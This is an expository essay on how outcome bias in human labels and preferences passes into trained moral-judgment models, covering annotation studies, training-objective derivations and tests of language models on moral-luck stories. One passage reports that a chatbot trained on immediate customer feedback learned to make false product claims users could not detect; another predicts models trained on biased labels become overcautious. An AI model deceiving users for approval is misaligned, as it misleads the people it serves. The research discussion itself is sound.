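A developer who wants a model to enforce a school dress code can collect labels in two ways. Annotators can look at a photograph and say whether the outfit breaks the code. Or they can say whether certain features are present, such as a short skirt, and a program can apply the code to their answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that the two methods give different labels even when the code depends only on those features, and that models trained on the two sets of labels produce different judgments.

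Their study was about the question annotators answer, not about outcomes. But unlike the experiments on outcome effects, it traced a systematic difference in labels through to trained models.

Balagopalan and colleagues made up four rules, each with three forbidden features, and collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each rule.

| Dataset | Features that break the rule | Extra violations when annotators judged features |
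|---|---|---|
| Clothing (dress code) | A lot of bare skin; text or pictures; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
| Meal (school food policy) | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Pet (apartment building's dog policy) | Large; badly groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Comment (forum guidelines) | Negative remarks about race, religion and the like; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

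Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled the items. In the descriptive condition, they said whether each feature was present and never saw the rule. A worker's label for an item became "violation" if they ticked any of the three features. In the normative condition, workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition.

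The last column of the table shows, in percentage points, how much higher the share of annotators who found a violation was in the descriptive condition. The average gap, regardless of direction, was about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and dogs. Zewe's MIT News article, *Study*, gives the range as 8 to 20 percent.

People who knew the rule were also less likely to report the features themselves, for 11 of the 12 features. For example, someone deciding whether a dog can live in a building may be less likely to call it aggressive than someone who is only describing its photograph. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that annotators give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm somebody. They did not test this explanation, but they tested others. Telling the descriptive group what the judgment was about, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school,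 did not close the gap. Whether people judged the rule before or after the features did not matter either.

The gaps may be larger than they would be for ordinary photographs, because Balagopalan and colleagues picked items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present. They also released the tasks for each condition in successive batches instead of randomly assigning workers to conditions, but the difference remained after they controlled for age and gender.

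### How the trained models judged

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image classifiers (ResNet-50) and text classifiers (ALBERT) on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using normative labels as the correct answers. In all four settings, the models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more likely to predict a violation where people given the rule had found none.

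The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or throwing away 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, replacing ALBERT with a larger model, BERT, raised accuracy by 2.1%, while keeping ALBERT and switching to normative labels raised it by 5.5%. This comparison is rough because the results for comments varied a good deal between training runs.

Models trained on normative labels did better partly because the test's correct answers were also normative. A model usually does better on a test labelled the same way as its training data, so the descriptive models would probably have scored higher if the correct answers had been descriptive. The experiment therefore shows that a model learns the standard behind its labels, but not which standard is right. For the same reason, if knowing the outcome affected the training and test labels in the same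 way, a model will score higher by learning that effect.

Every label in the descriptive condition came from the same question about features, whereas a bad ending affects only the labels of stories that have one. What the model learns therefore depends on whether its input includes the ending.

### With the ending and without it

Suppose annotators rate blame from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more blame. One annotator's rating is

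rating = u(x) + βb + e

Here x is the story without its ending, and u(x) is the average rating it would get if the ending had no influence. The variable b, which stood for the whole shift in the equation for Maria's ladder, is now 1 after a bad ending and 0 otherwise, and β is the outcome effect in points. As before, e is the annotator's own deviation, which averages zero.

Many models train by minimising squared error, which means choosing the prediction f that makes the average of (rating − f)² as small as possible. For any group of examples that are identical as far as the model's input goes, that average equals

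variance of the ratings + (mean rating − f)²

The model can't change the variance, so the best it can do is predict the mean. If the input includes the ending, stories with good and bad endings form separate groups, and the best prediction is

u(x) + βb

The model has then learned the outcome effect as a rule: add β points when things go badly.

If the input leaves out the ending, both kinds of story fall into the same group, and the best prediction is

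u(x) + β × P(b = 1 | x)

where P(b = 1 | x) is the share of stories like x in the training data that end badly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the general version of this result. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the model's input, and they show that least-squares training averages over it.

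Suppose, for illustration, that u(x) is 3.0 and β is 1.3, which is about how much the flood raised blame in Kneer and Skoczeń's farm story. Suppose also that the developer treats any prediction above 4 as "blameworthy".

| Ending in the model's input | Similar training stories that end badly | Predicted blame | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Any share | 3.0 | Not blameworthy |
| Bad | Any share | 4.3 | Blameworthy |
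| None | 5% | 3.07 | Not blameworthy |
| None | 60% | 3.78 | Not blameworthy |

When the input includes the ending, the model predicts opposite verdicts for the same conduct, depending on how the story ended. If the ending is left out, lucky and unlucky people get the same prediction, but both receive part of the penalty for a bad ending. If 5% of similar stories end badly, the extra blame is negligible. If 60% do, as might happen when a developer collects stories from accident reports, it is more than three quarters of a point. The verdict would change once 77% ended badly.

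The share of stories that end badly can differ by topic. If 85% of the ladder stories in a dataset end in a fall and 5% of the book-lending stories end badly, the model's prediction for a careful person who lends a ladder will be about one point higher than for an equally careful person who lends a book. The model's input would not show why, because the endings that caused the difference have been removed.

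A developer may create this situation by accident if annotators rate the full stories and someone later deletes the endings so that the model will judge conduct alone. The ratings still include β. The deletion is also rarely complete, because a verb such as "ruined" or a detail the writer added in hindsight can reveal the ending. The prediction then falls between 3.0 and 4.3, depending on how strongly the remaining clues suggest harm.

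The formula without endings has some merit. Conduct that often ends badly is usually riskier, so adding blame in proportion to the chance of harm looks like a fair way to judge people on what they could have known. But the annotators have probably already taken obvious risks into account in u(x), in which case the model counts them twice. The formula also uses the frequency of harm in the dataset, which may be far from the frequency in the world, where most ladders hold.

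Two assumptions make the result tidier than it would be in practice. The first is that β is the same for every story. The experiments with Cynthia and the pile of leaves suggest that a death adds more punishment for a careless person than for a careful one. If the same is true of blame, the model learns a different β for each kind of story. The second assumption is that training reaches the best possible prediction, which real models with limited data only approximate.

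With yes-or-no labels, the model is also trained towards the average label, because cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, is lowest when the prediction equals that average. For example, 30% of annotators might call an act wrong after a good ending and 60% after a bad one. If 60% of such stories in the training data end badly, a model that doesn't see the ending should give the label "wrong" a probability of 48%.

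### Why more annotators do not help

As with Maria's ladder, averaging shrinks only the random part of a label. Suppose, again as an illustration, that individual ratings of a story with a bad ending have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and that β is still 1.3. With K annotators, the average squared distance between the label and u(x) is then β² + 1.5²/K. The last column gives β² as a share of that total, which shows how quickly the shift comes to dominate as K grows.

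| Annotators per story | Typical random error | Shift from the ending | Share of squared error due to the ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 79% |
| 20 | 0.34 | 1.30 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.30 | 99% |

Using a hundred annotators instead of five makes the labels look much more reliable, because two panels of that size would nearly always agree, but the value they agree on, 4.3, still includes the bias β. Collecting more stories of the same kind doesn't remove the bias either, since it helps the model estimate u(x) + β precisely.

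Majority voting can amplify outcome bias. Suppose 40% of people would call an act wrong after a good ending and 60% would after a bad one. With a single annotator, the chance of a "wrong" label differs by 20 points between the two endings. With three annotators, the chances are 35% and 65%. With 25 they are about 15% and 85%, and with 101 they are about 2% and 98%. In this example, a developer who adds annotators to be thorough turns a modest difference of opinion into labels that depend almost entirely on the ending.

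The gaps in the study of dress codes and dogs were differences between averages of 20 real annotators, so averaging had not removed them. A similar problem arises in universities, where students who get good grades tend to rate their courses more highly. Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations*, model a course rating as the sum of true quality, a bias caused by the student's grade, and noise, and warn that taking the mean or median may not be enough. They correct the ratings using the order of the grades, assuming that higher grades bias students' ratings further upwards.

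Their correction would be hard to apply to moral labels. Students on a course usually get a range of grades, so the university can compare how people with different outcomes rate the same teaching. Everyone who rates Maria has read that the rung broke, so no such comparison is possible.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't avoid the problem if the judges share the same biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a method of combining several AI judges to train a model, and acknowledges that the method reduces individual judges' biases but not the ones they share.

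### When annotators compare two answers

Developers of chatbots often ask annotators which of two responses is better instead of asking for a score. They then train a reward model, which gives each response a number, and adjust the chatbot to produce responses with higher numbers. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

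Suppose annotators compare two people who lent out ladders with equal care, and a bad ending lowers a lender's score by 1.3 units on this scale. (The number is only for convenience, because these units differ from points on the blame scale.) If only one ladder broke, the lender whose ladder held wins 79% of the comparisons. A reward model that is shown both endings can match that figure by scoring the other lender 1.3 lower. If both ladders broke, the two penalties cancel, so the outcome affects a comparison only when the endings differ.

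Bias reaches the model less directly when annotators compare chatbot responses, because both responses are about the same story. Say Maria writes that her neighbour has broken his hip in a fall and asks whether she did anything wrong. One response says that she took reasonable care, and the other says that she should have known better. If annotators choose the second response more often when the story ends in a fall, the reward model learns to score blame more highly after falls, and the chatbot then learns to assign blame in those cases.

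The labels would not reveal any of this. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes that a preference label records which response people preferred but not why, so a reward model can reproduce undesirable tendencies in their judgments without revealing the causes. Further training may also enlarge the effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which is about how annotators' condition changes as they work, cites research showing that optimisation can amplify flaws in a learned reward.

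If the model's input leaves out the ending, training on comparisons gives different results from training on scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other options, so a narrow defeat counts the same as a large one.

In an example that uses approval ratings instead of blame, a driver can either speed to get a friend to the airport on time or drive at the limit and make the friend miss the flight. Annotators rate speeding 5 if everyone arrives safely and 1 if there is a crash. They always rate driving at the limit 4.8.

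| Share of speeding stories that end in a crash | Average rating for speeding | Comparisons that speeding wins | Ranked first by average rating | Ranked first by comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 | 90% | Slower drive | Speeding |
| 60% | 2.6 | 40% | Slower drive | Slower drive |

At a crash rate of 10%, the crashes lower speeding's average enough to put it second, but speeding loses only one comparison in ten. Comparisons can therefore make a model too lenient about conduct that usually turns out fine but occasionally ends terribly. If more than half of the stories end in a crash, speeding loses most comparisons, however small the real risk. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates the Borda result and notes that it applies to unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model. Real training uses a sparse sample of comparisons, so it follows the rule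 only approximately.

Researchers who train agents from people's comparisons of whole sequences of actions have to assume something about how people choose between them. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), the dominant assumption is that people choose the sequence with the better outcomes, measured by adding up the rewards along the way. The alternative is that they choose by regret, which measures how far each action fell short of the best one available at the time. When chance is involved, regret uses an action's expected value and ignores how it happened to turn out, which makes it close to a mathematical version of judging someone ex ante.

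Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, use a lottery ticket to explain the difference between outcome-based and regret-based comparisons. From the first, a learner learns that winning is better than losing, and from the second, that buying the ticket was a poor decision. They tested whether annotators would switch between the two if the question changed. People watched pairs of routes through a simple driving game and answered "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

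The question about outcomes shifted people's choices slightly but significantly towards the outcome-based pattern. The question about decision-making did not significantly shift choices towards regret, but with only nine people per question, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. Both more specific questions still led to learned rewards that produced near-optimal driving more often than the plain question did, as long as the training method made the matching assumption.

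The game had no element of chance, so good decisions and good prospects always went together. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore ran a version with tunnels that send the vehicle to a random exit, so a sensible choice could end badly. Ten people answered the question about decision-making, and again their choices did not shift significantly towards regret. The rewards learned from their answers were better than those learned from the plain question only when the training set was large. This version is the closer parallel to moral luck, and its results give little assurance that asking about the decision is enough to keep luck out of the reward.

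### What the trained model might do

The equations predict which mistakes to look for, but not how large they will be in a given model. A large language model has learned a great deal before anyone trains it on moral labels, so it may already have an outcome effect, which researchers have measured with the flooded-farm story.

The most direct prediction is that the model will overblame unlucky people. A model that has learned to add 1.3 points after a bad ending will do so even when, in the story, Maria checked the ladder and could not have found the fault. This penalty can outweigh differences in conduct. Suppose another owner lends out a ladder without looking at it, and the neighbour climbs down safely. Annotators would rate this owner 3.8 for blame if endings had no influence. The model gives this owner 3.8 and Maria 4.3, so it rates the careful lender as blameworthy but not the careless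 one. This reversal happens whenever the difference in conduct changes the blame rating by less than β.

That careless owner is also an example of someone who was reckless, got lucky and escaped criticism. The equation may understate this problem because it assumes that good endings have no effect. If a safe return also lowers the blame rating by half a point, conduct that deserves a 4.4 falls below the cutoff. The bypass experiments don't establish how large that reduction is.

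Outcome bias in the labels can lead a model to advise against justified risks. In the case of the physician deciding on a bypass operation with an 8% risk of death, suppose that people uninfluenced by endings would rate blame at 2.0 for operating and 2.3 for leaving the patient as he is. If 8% of the training stories about operations end in death, a model that judges the decision without an ending predicts 2.10 for operating, which is still the better option. If 40% end in death, perhaps because people write about operations that went wrong, the prediction rises to 2.52 and the model favours not operating.

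Such data favours doing nothing because the harm from inaction is slow. The untreated man lives with chest pain and dies five years earlier than he might have, but a short story about the decision is unlikely to continue that long. A model trained to avoid blame could therefore become too cautious in general, favouring whichever option's failures are less visible.

### Looking for a direct test

A direct test would collect two sets of labels for the same stories, one from annotators who had read the endings and one from annotators who had not, then train a model on each set and compare the models' judgments. Searches of the machine-learning literature found no such study for moral judgment. The claim that an outcome effect in labels leads to an outcome effect in a trained model therefore rests on the derivation and on parallels such as the dress-code study.

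In the closest experiment, which is about shopping advice, knowing the outcome improved the labels. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to help customers choose products whose features only the chatbot could see. A larger language model played the customer and supplied the feedback. One chatbot was trained on feedback given right after the conversation, and the other on feedback given after the simulated customer had decided whether to buy and learned how the purchase turned out.

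Two hundred people then tried chatbots trained in each way. Satisfaction at the end of the conversation was about the same for both chatbots, but the outcomes differed. On a scale where 1 is the best possible purchase, 0 is no purchase and −1 is a product that lacks the required feature, people scored −0.16 on average with the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 0.43 with the one trained on feedback after the outcome. They regretted their decisions 64% of the time with the first chatbot and 23% with the second.

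The chatbot trained on immediate feedback had learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution. Customers could not detect this until they knew what they had bought, so the outcome gave them evidence about the advice itself. The broken rung gives no such evidence to an annotator who already knows what Maria checked and what she found. The shopping study is a good argument against hiding endings that reveal something the annotator could not otherwise know, but it doesn't address cases that differ only in luck.

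*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studies notes that AI agents write for themselves rather than training labels. In its experiment, each of 11 language models read about an earlier run of a routine task, such as sending invoices, in which the agent could use either of two tools. One tool had a clearly better record. The runs differed only in luck, and in some of them the agent had sensibly chosen the better tool but it had failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from the run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, along with the full record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run.

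The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given a lesson from a chance failure, and 0.4% of the time when given an irrelevant note instead, although they had the same record and knew about the same failure in both cases. The effect was much weaker when the record stated that failures were independent, and some of the remaining switching may have been reasonable, since a recent failure can signal a fault that is still there. Six of the 11 models chose the worse tool more often with the lesson, while any effect in the other five was small.

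This is much like the penalty on justified risks, in which a good decision fails, someone records the failure as a lesson, and a later decision is worse for it. But when the worse tool succeeded by luck, the lesson from that run did not noticeably add to the outcome's influence on the next choice. The record the models saw clearly showed which tool was better, so they had a reason to ignore the lucky success. A model trained only on moral labels might not have such a reason.

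## Language models given the flooded-farm story

A developer can check a trained model for an outcome effect by giving it the stories psychologists give people. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight human experiments with language models, including the one about Ms. Russel's farm. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70b and Google's Gemini Pro, which are all long out of date.

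Each model was given the story 100 times. In each run, the model first read the story without its ending and estimated the risk of a flood, both objectively and from Ms. Russel's position. It then received its estimates back with one of the two endings and answered the same six questions as Kneer and Skoczeń's participants. The early estimates were meant to anchor the later answers, since someone who has just put the risk at 30% may hesitate to raise it after reading about a flood.

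The story's ending changed all six ratings from GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, but only the two probability ratings from Gemini Pro. The significant effects on the models' ratings ranged from a Cohen's d of 1.43 to 5.97, while the largest effect among people in the same experiment was 0.83. Claude 2.1's d for recklessness was 5.21, even though the story states what Ms. Russel believed.

Many runs did not produce usable numbers, so Almeida and colleagues kept 99 from GPT-4, 77 from Claude 2.1, 54 from Llama 2 and only 28 from Gemini Pro. Llama 2's results have another problem, because its two groups of runs gave different probability estimates before the model had read any ending (d = 0.60). That difference may be chance, but if Llama 2 failed to give numbers more often after reading about the deaths, discarding those runs would also have made the groups different.

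### What a d of 5.97 means for a model

Because d depends on the spread of the answers, it means something different for a model than for a group of people. A hundred runs of GPT-4 are a hundred answers from one system, and their spread depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each answer.

Suppose people's blame ratings average 4 after a good ending and 5 after a bad one, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Dividing the one-point difference by the standard deviation gives a d of 0.67. If a model's ratings have the same averages but a standard deviation of 0.25, its d is 4. The bad ending raises the average rating by one point in both cases, and the model's d is larger only because its ratings vary less.

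In the farm experiment, the standard deviation averaged 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people. At the models' average standard deviation, the largest human effect would rise from a d of 0.83 to about 1.5. Low variation could therefore account for the smallest of the models' effects, but a d of 5.97 would require a difference between mean answers about four times as large as people's, or much less variation than the models averaged.

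Almeida and colleagues also compared the raw ratings and found that the size of the ending's effect differed between people and models on every question. They concluded that all the models except Gemini Pro were more sensitive to the ending than people were. The models probably do exaggerate the effect, but by less than the values of d suggest. For a developer, the gap in points matters more than d because it determines whether a verdict changes.

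Newer models still tend to give the same answer each time they are asked a question. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of how responsible models hold patients for their illness, individual models often gave the same answer in most trials. But a small spread across a hundred runs of one prompt does not show whether different wording would change the answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices could change when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

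### Both endings at once

When people see both possible endings of Ms. Russel's story, they rate her probability estimates and negligence nearly the same for each, but their ratings of blame and punishment still differ somewhat. Almeida and colleagues also gave the models this version, without the early estimates.

| Model | Usable runs | Effect of the ending when the model saw both |
|---|---|---|
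| GPT-4 | 99 | Significant only for blame and punishment |
| Claude 2.1 | 86 | Large for everything except objective probability |
| Llama 2 | 90 | Larger than before for everything except subjective probability |
| Gemini Pro | 27 | None significant |

GPT-4 put the objective probability of a flood at 50% for both endings in all 99 runs. It also no longer rated one farmer as more reckless or negligent than the other, but it still assigned the unlucky one more blame and punishment. Its average ratings resemble the human averages, but most people gave both farmers the same blame rating. Only a minority blamed the unlucky farmer more, whereas GPT-4 did so with very little variation between runs.

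When Claude 2.1 saw both endings, the ending's effect on its negligence ratings fell from 5.77 to 1.73, but the effect on blame rose from 4.47 to 6.37 and the effect on punishment rose from 2.86 to 5.62. Some of that rise may only mean that its answers became more uniform. Llama 2 became more sensitive to the ending on five of the six ratings, whereas people become less sensitive. A developer who uses a model as an annotator cannot assume that showing it both endings will make it more even-handed.

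The study's correlations make the models look more like people. On the side-by-side version, Llama 2's average answers correlated with people's at 0.82, and GPT-4's at 0.96. But people answered two questions on a scale to 100 and four on a scale to 7, and the researchers seem not to have converted the answers to a common scale, since the average standard deviation for people was 9.99, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. In that case, any model that followed the instructions would have had a high correlation, because its probability ratings would be much larger than its blame ratings.

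### Hindsight in current models

The most recent test, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), covers hindsight bias but not blame. Jhang used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In one condition, the model estimated how likely an outcome was. In another, Jhang told the model that the outcome had happened and asked it to ignore this and predict from the situation alone.

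When instructed to set the outcome aside, GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash slightly underestimated its probability, whereas Fischhoff's students still overestimated it when given a similar instruction. Jhang did not identify the cause, but notes that the situations are public and may have been in the models' training data, and that the wording of the question may have contributed. Without the instruction, estimates were 3.9 points higher for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 points higher for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its higher reasoning setting.

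These results do not rule out hindsight bias in longer or less familiar cases. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models compared clinical timelines and their judgments shifted with the outcome, as hindsight bias would predict.

If current models really have little hindsight bias, they may also blame unlucky people less than the 2023 models did, because the flood affected people's blame mainly through their judgments of probability and negligence. Most of the flood's effect on punishment did not come through those judgments, so a model could estimate the risk perfectly and still recommend a harsher punishment for Ms. Russel because three people died. Only a test that asks current models about punishment would show whether they do this.

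### Hiding the ending from a model

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore how the story ended. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) reports tests of similar instructions to ignore race and gender. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, made yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Christian and Mazor compared each answer with the one the same model gave when the description left out race and gender.

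They measured the distance between the two answers in log-odds. A shift of 3.85 on this scale turns a 50% chance of "yes" into a 98% chance.

| What the model was told | Distance from blind answer, GPT-4.1 | Distance from blind answer, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Decide as if you did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
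| Consider only a redacted copy, placed later in the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

The instructions reduced some of the models' preferences for particular groups, but every instruction moved the models' answers further from their blind answers. Even the redacted copy did not help while the original description was still in the conversation. These models are older than Jhang's, which did better with a similar request. Newer models may therefore not fail in the same way.

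Sending the redacted description to a fresh copy of the model does work, because that copy cannot react to details it never received. Christian and Mazor gave the models a software tool for doing this. GPT-4.1 used it in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and in 35% when asked what it would have decided without knowing them. The descriptions it sent never mentioned either directly, but they sometimes included a "he" or "she" that revealed the person's gender. A word like "ruined" could reveal a story's ending in the same way.

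A fresh copy only partly solves the problem of outcome effects. It would rate Maria the same whether or not the ladder broke, but if the model learned from labels that penalise bad endings, the rating may still include part of that penalty.

Jhang also tested whether models judge better when they give five weighted estimates instead of one, and the results depended on the model. After learning that an outcome had happened, a model should give it a probability close to 100%. Asking for five estimates moved gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, about 10 points further from that answer and moved Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 4 points closer. For reconstructed predictions, the five-estimate format raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's estimates by about 4.5 points at its higher setting, in the direction of hindsight bias.

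### Ordinary text, preference labels or moral datasets

A language model could learn to blame unlucky people at several stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, which includes many news reports, court judgments and arguments about who was to blame for an accident. Fine-tuning follows, and usually includes instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests and good answers, and training on people's preferences between answers. Developers may also add moral datasets such as Moral Stories.

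Almeida and colleagues could not tell these sources apart because all four models they tested had already had preference training. With open models, researchers can often download both the pretrained and fine-tuned versions and compare them.

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) made that comparison for a related bias, the Knobe effect. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful. In his story, a company chairman approves a profitable programme and does not care that it will also affect the environment. When the programme harms the environment, 82% of people say he harmed it intentionally, but only 23% say he helped it intentionally when the programme helps.

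Raimondi and colleagues gave models 80 stories of this type and asked them to rate intention from 0 to 10. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for harmful side effects than for helpful ones.

| Model | Pretrained version | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

The gap in a human study with 22 participants was 3.15. In the three smaller models, Raimondi and colleagues nearly eliminated the gap by replacing the fine-tuned model's internal activity at one layer with the pretrained version's. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that the bias is located in one place, because they report the layer where the replacement worked best, and the replacement discards everything the fine-tuned model had computed up to that point.

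The table suggests that fine-tuning produces the effect, but a pretrained model has not learned to answer questions. It may give a number near the middle of the scale because it is continuing the text, with little use of the story. Fine-tuning also combined several kinds of training, so the comparison can't show whether preference labels were responsible. The characters know about the side effects in advance, so the stories are about foreseen harm rather than bad luck.

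Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, attribute models' biases more to pretraining than to finetuning. They finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own instruction datasets and on each other's. If biases come from the instruction data, models finetuned on the same dataset should have similar biases, whereas if they come from pretraining, the two versions of OLMo should resemble each other more.

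Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 biases and found that the models grouped mainly by their pretraining. On a measure of how distinct the groups are, with a maximum of 1, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. Both groupings are weak, but pretraining clearly explains more of the differences in bias between models. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

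The 32 biases probably included hindsight bias, since 30 of them came from a set of tests by Malberg and colleagues that Jhang describes as covering it. But the grouping reflects all the biases together, so hindsight bias could be an exception. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as training data, and the experiment did not include preference training.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A model may pick up a tendency from ordinary text but hardly show it until fine-tuning teaches it to answer questions. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning amplifies an existing tendency, and Itzhak and colleagues assume something similar. If outcome effects work this way, removing bias from the moral labels would help less than a developer might hope, because the model would already have the bias. Neither study trained a model on moral labels, so it is still unknown how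 much bias those labels add.

### Why matching human ratings is weak evidence about labels

Suppose a model gives Ms. Russel 1.3 points more blame when the farm floods, just as people do. We would expect this if it had learned from labels with an outcome effect of that size. It might also show the same gap if it had learned from newspaper reports about negligent employers. Or it might be reasonably inferring from the flood that the risk was higher.

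Similar ratings can also come from different ways of judging. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judge pairs of contestants trying to lift a box. The force each contestant exerted was their strength multiplied by their effort. A contestant with a strength of 5 and 80% effort exerts a force of 4, and so does one with a strength of 8 and 50% effort.

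If the lift fails, people blame the stronger contestant more, for not trying harder. The models blamed both contestants about equally because they judged mainly by force. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 for credit but only 0.46 for blame, so the credit ratings alone would not have revealed the difference. GPT-4 gave less weight than people did to effort, which contestants control, so its judgments depended more on strength, which is outside their control.

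*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b. The models read about a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. Like people, they generally rated the physician more favorably for reporting it. Every model also rated the physician who reported as more motivated to help others, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points on a six-point scale, but people did not. People saw more hostility in reporting than in keeping quiet, while the models' hostility ratings showed no consistent change. Wu and Dreher do not claim to know whether these differences come from pretraining, later training or the way the models use the scale.

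Familiar stories make models' moral ratings look even closer to people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models' ratings of 30 existing moral scenarios closely matched human ratings, but didn't reflect small wording changes that mattered to people. People rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about the same.

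Even the exaggerated effects in the 2023 models are hard to trace to labels. Training on individual ratings should reproduce the point gap seen in human ratings, not enlarge it. A larger gap could come from majority-vote labels, but preference training that rewards firm answers could equally be the cause.

To find the source of the gap in blame, a researcher would have to give the farm story to the same model after each stage of its training. OLMo is a good candidate because its training data and methods are public. If the gap already exists after instruction tuning, before any training on moral labels, those labels cannot have created it, though they may still widen it.

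## Remedies tested on raters

A developer can do little about what a model has already absorbed from ordinary text, but can change how people label its training data. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the effect of outcomes on people's judgments, mostly out of concern about jury decisions.

Kneer and Skoczeń tried three remedies, first on readers of the flooded-farm story and then on readers of the one about John, who speeds through an intersection. Some participants estimated the risk before they learned the ending. Others read two possible endings and then learned which one had happened. A third group read an expert's estimate of the risk. The table shows how strongly the ending affected blame and punishment (Cohen's d) with and without each remedy.

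| Remedy | Story | Blame, without | Blame, with | Punishment, without | Punishment, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the risk first | Farm | 0.70 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| Estimate the risk first | Driver | 0.52 | 0.68 | 1.45 | 0.91 |
| Read the other ending too | Farm | 0.94 | 0.48 | 1.22 | 0.44 |
| Read the other ending too | Driver | 0.52 | Not significant | 1.45 | 0.91 |
| Read an expert's figure | Farm | 0.70 | 0.38 | 1.18 | 0.63 |
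| Read an expert's figure | Driver | 0.52 | 0.40 | 1.45 | 1.12 |

### Estimating the risk first

In Experiment 3, 175 people read about Ms. Russel's farm and estimated the risk. They then read one of the endings, estimated the risk again and rated her conduct. Almeida and colleagues later used the same order with their language models.

The first estimates did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the second ones did. Among people who had made an early estimate, the ending's effect on estimates of the objective probability of a flood was 0.57, compared with 0.66 among people who had not. Its effect on blame was 0.56, compared with 0.70. The people who made an early estimate were chosen at random, so the comparison is fair, but none of the reductions was statistically significant.

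A fall of 0.14 could also easily be noise. Kneer and Skoczeń measured the effect on blame twice in the farm story without any remedy, and got 0.70 and then 0.94. In the driver story (Experiment 8), the effect on blame was larger with the early estimate than without it, even though the ending no longer had a significant effect on ratings of probability or negligence.

People who give an early estimate can still decide, after reading about the deaths, that they guessed too low. On Hedden's view, that conclusion can be sensible.

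### Showing the ending that did not happen

Some of the 321 participants in Experiment 4 read the farm story with one ending, as usual. The rest first read that the river could either stay low or flood and cause deaths, and then learned which had happened. In a 2015 study, Lench and colleagues had asked people to imagine another outcome. Kneer and Skoczeń described one instead, so that everyone would have the same alternative in mind.

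The ending's effect on blame fell by about half, and its effect on punishment by almost two-thirds. The ending no longer significantly affected ratings of probability, recklessness or negligence. In the driver story (Experiment 9), it no longer significantly affected blame either, but its effect on punishment was still large.

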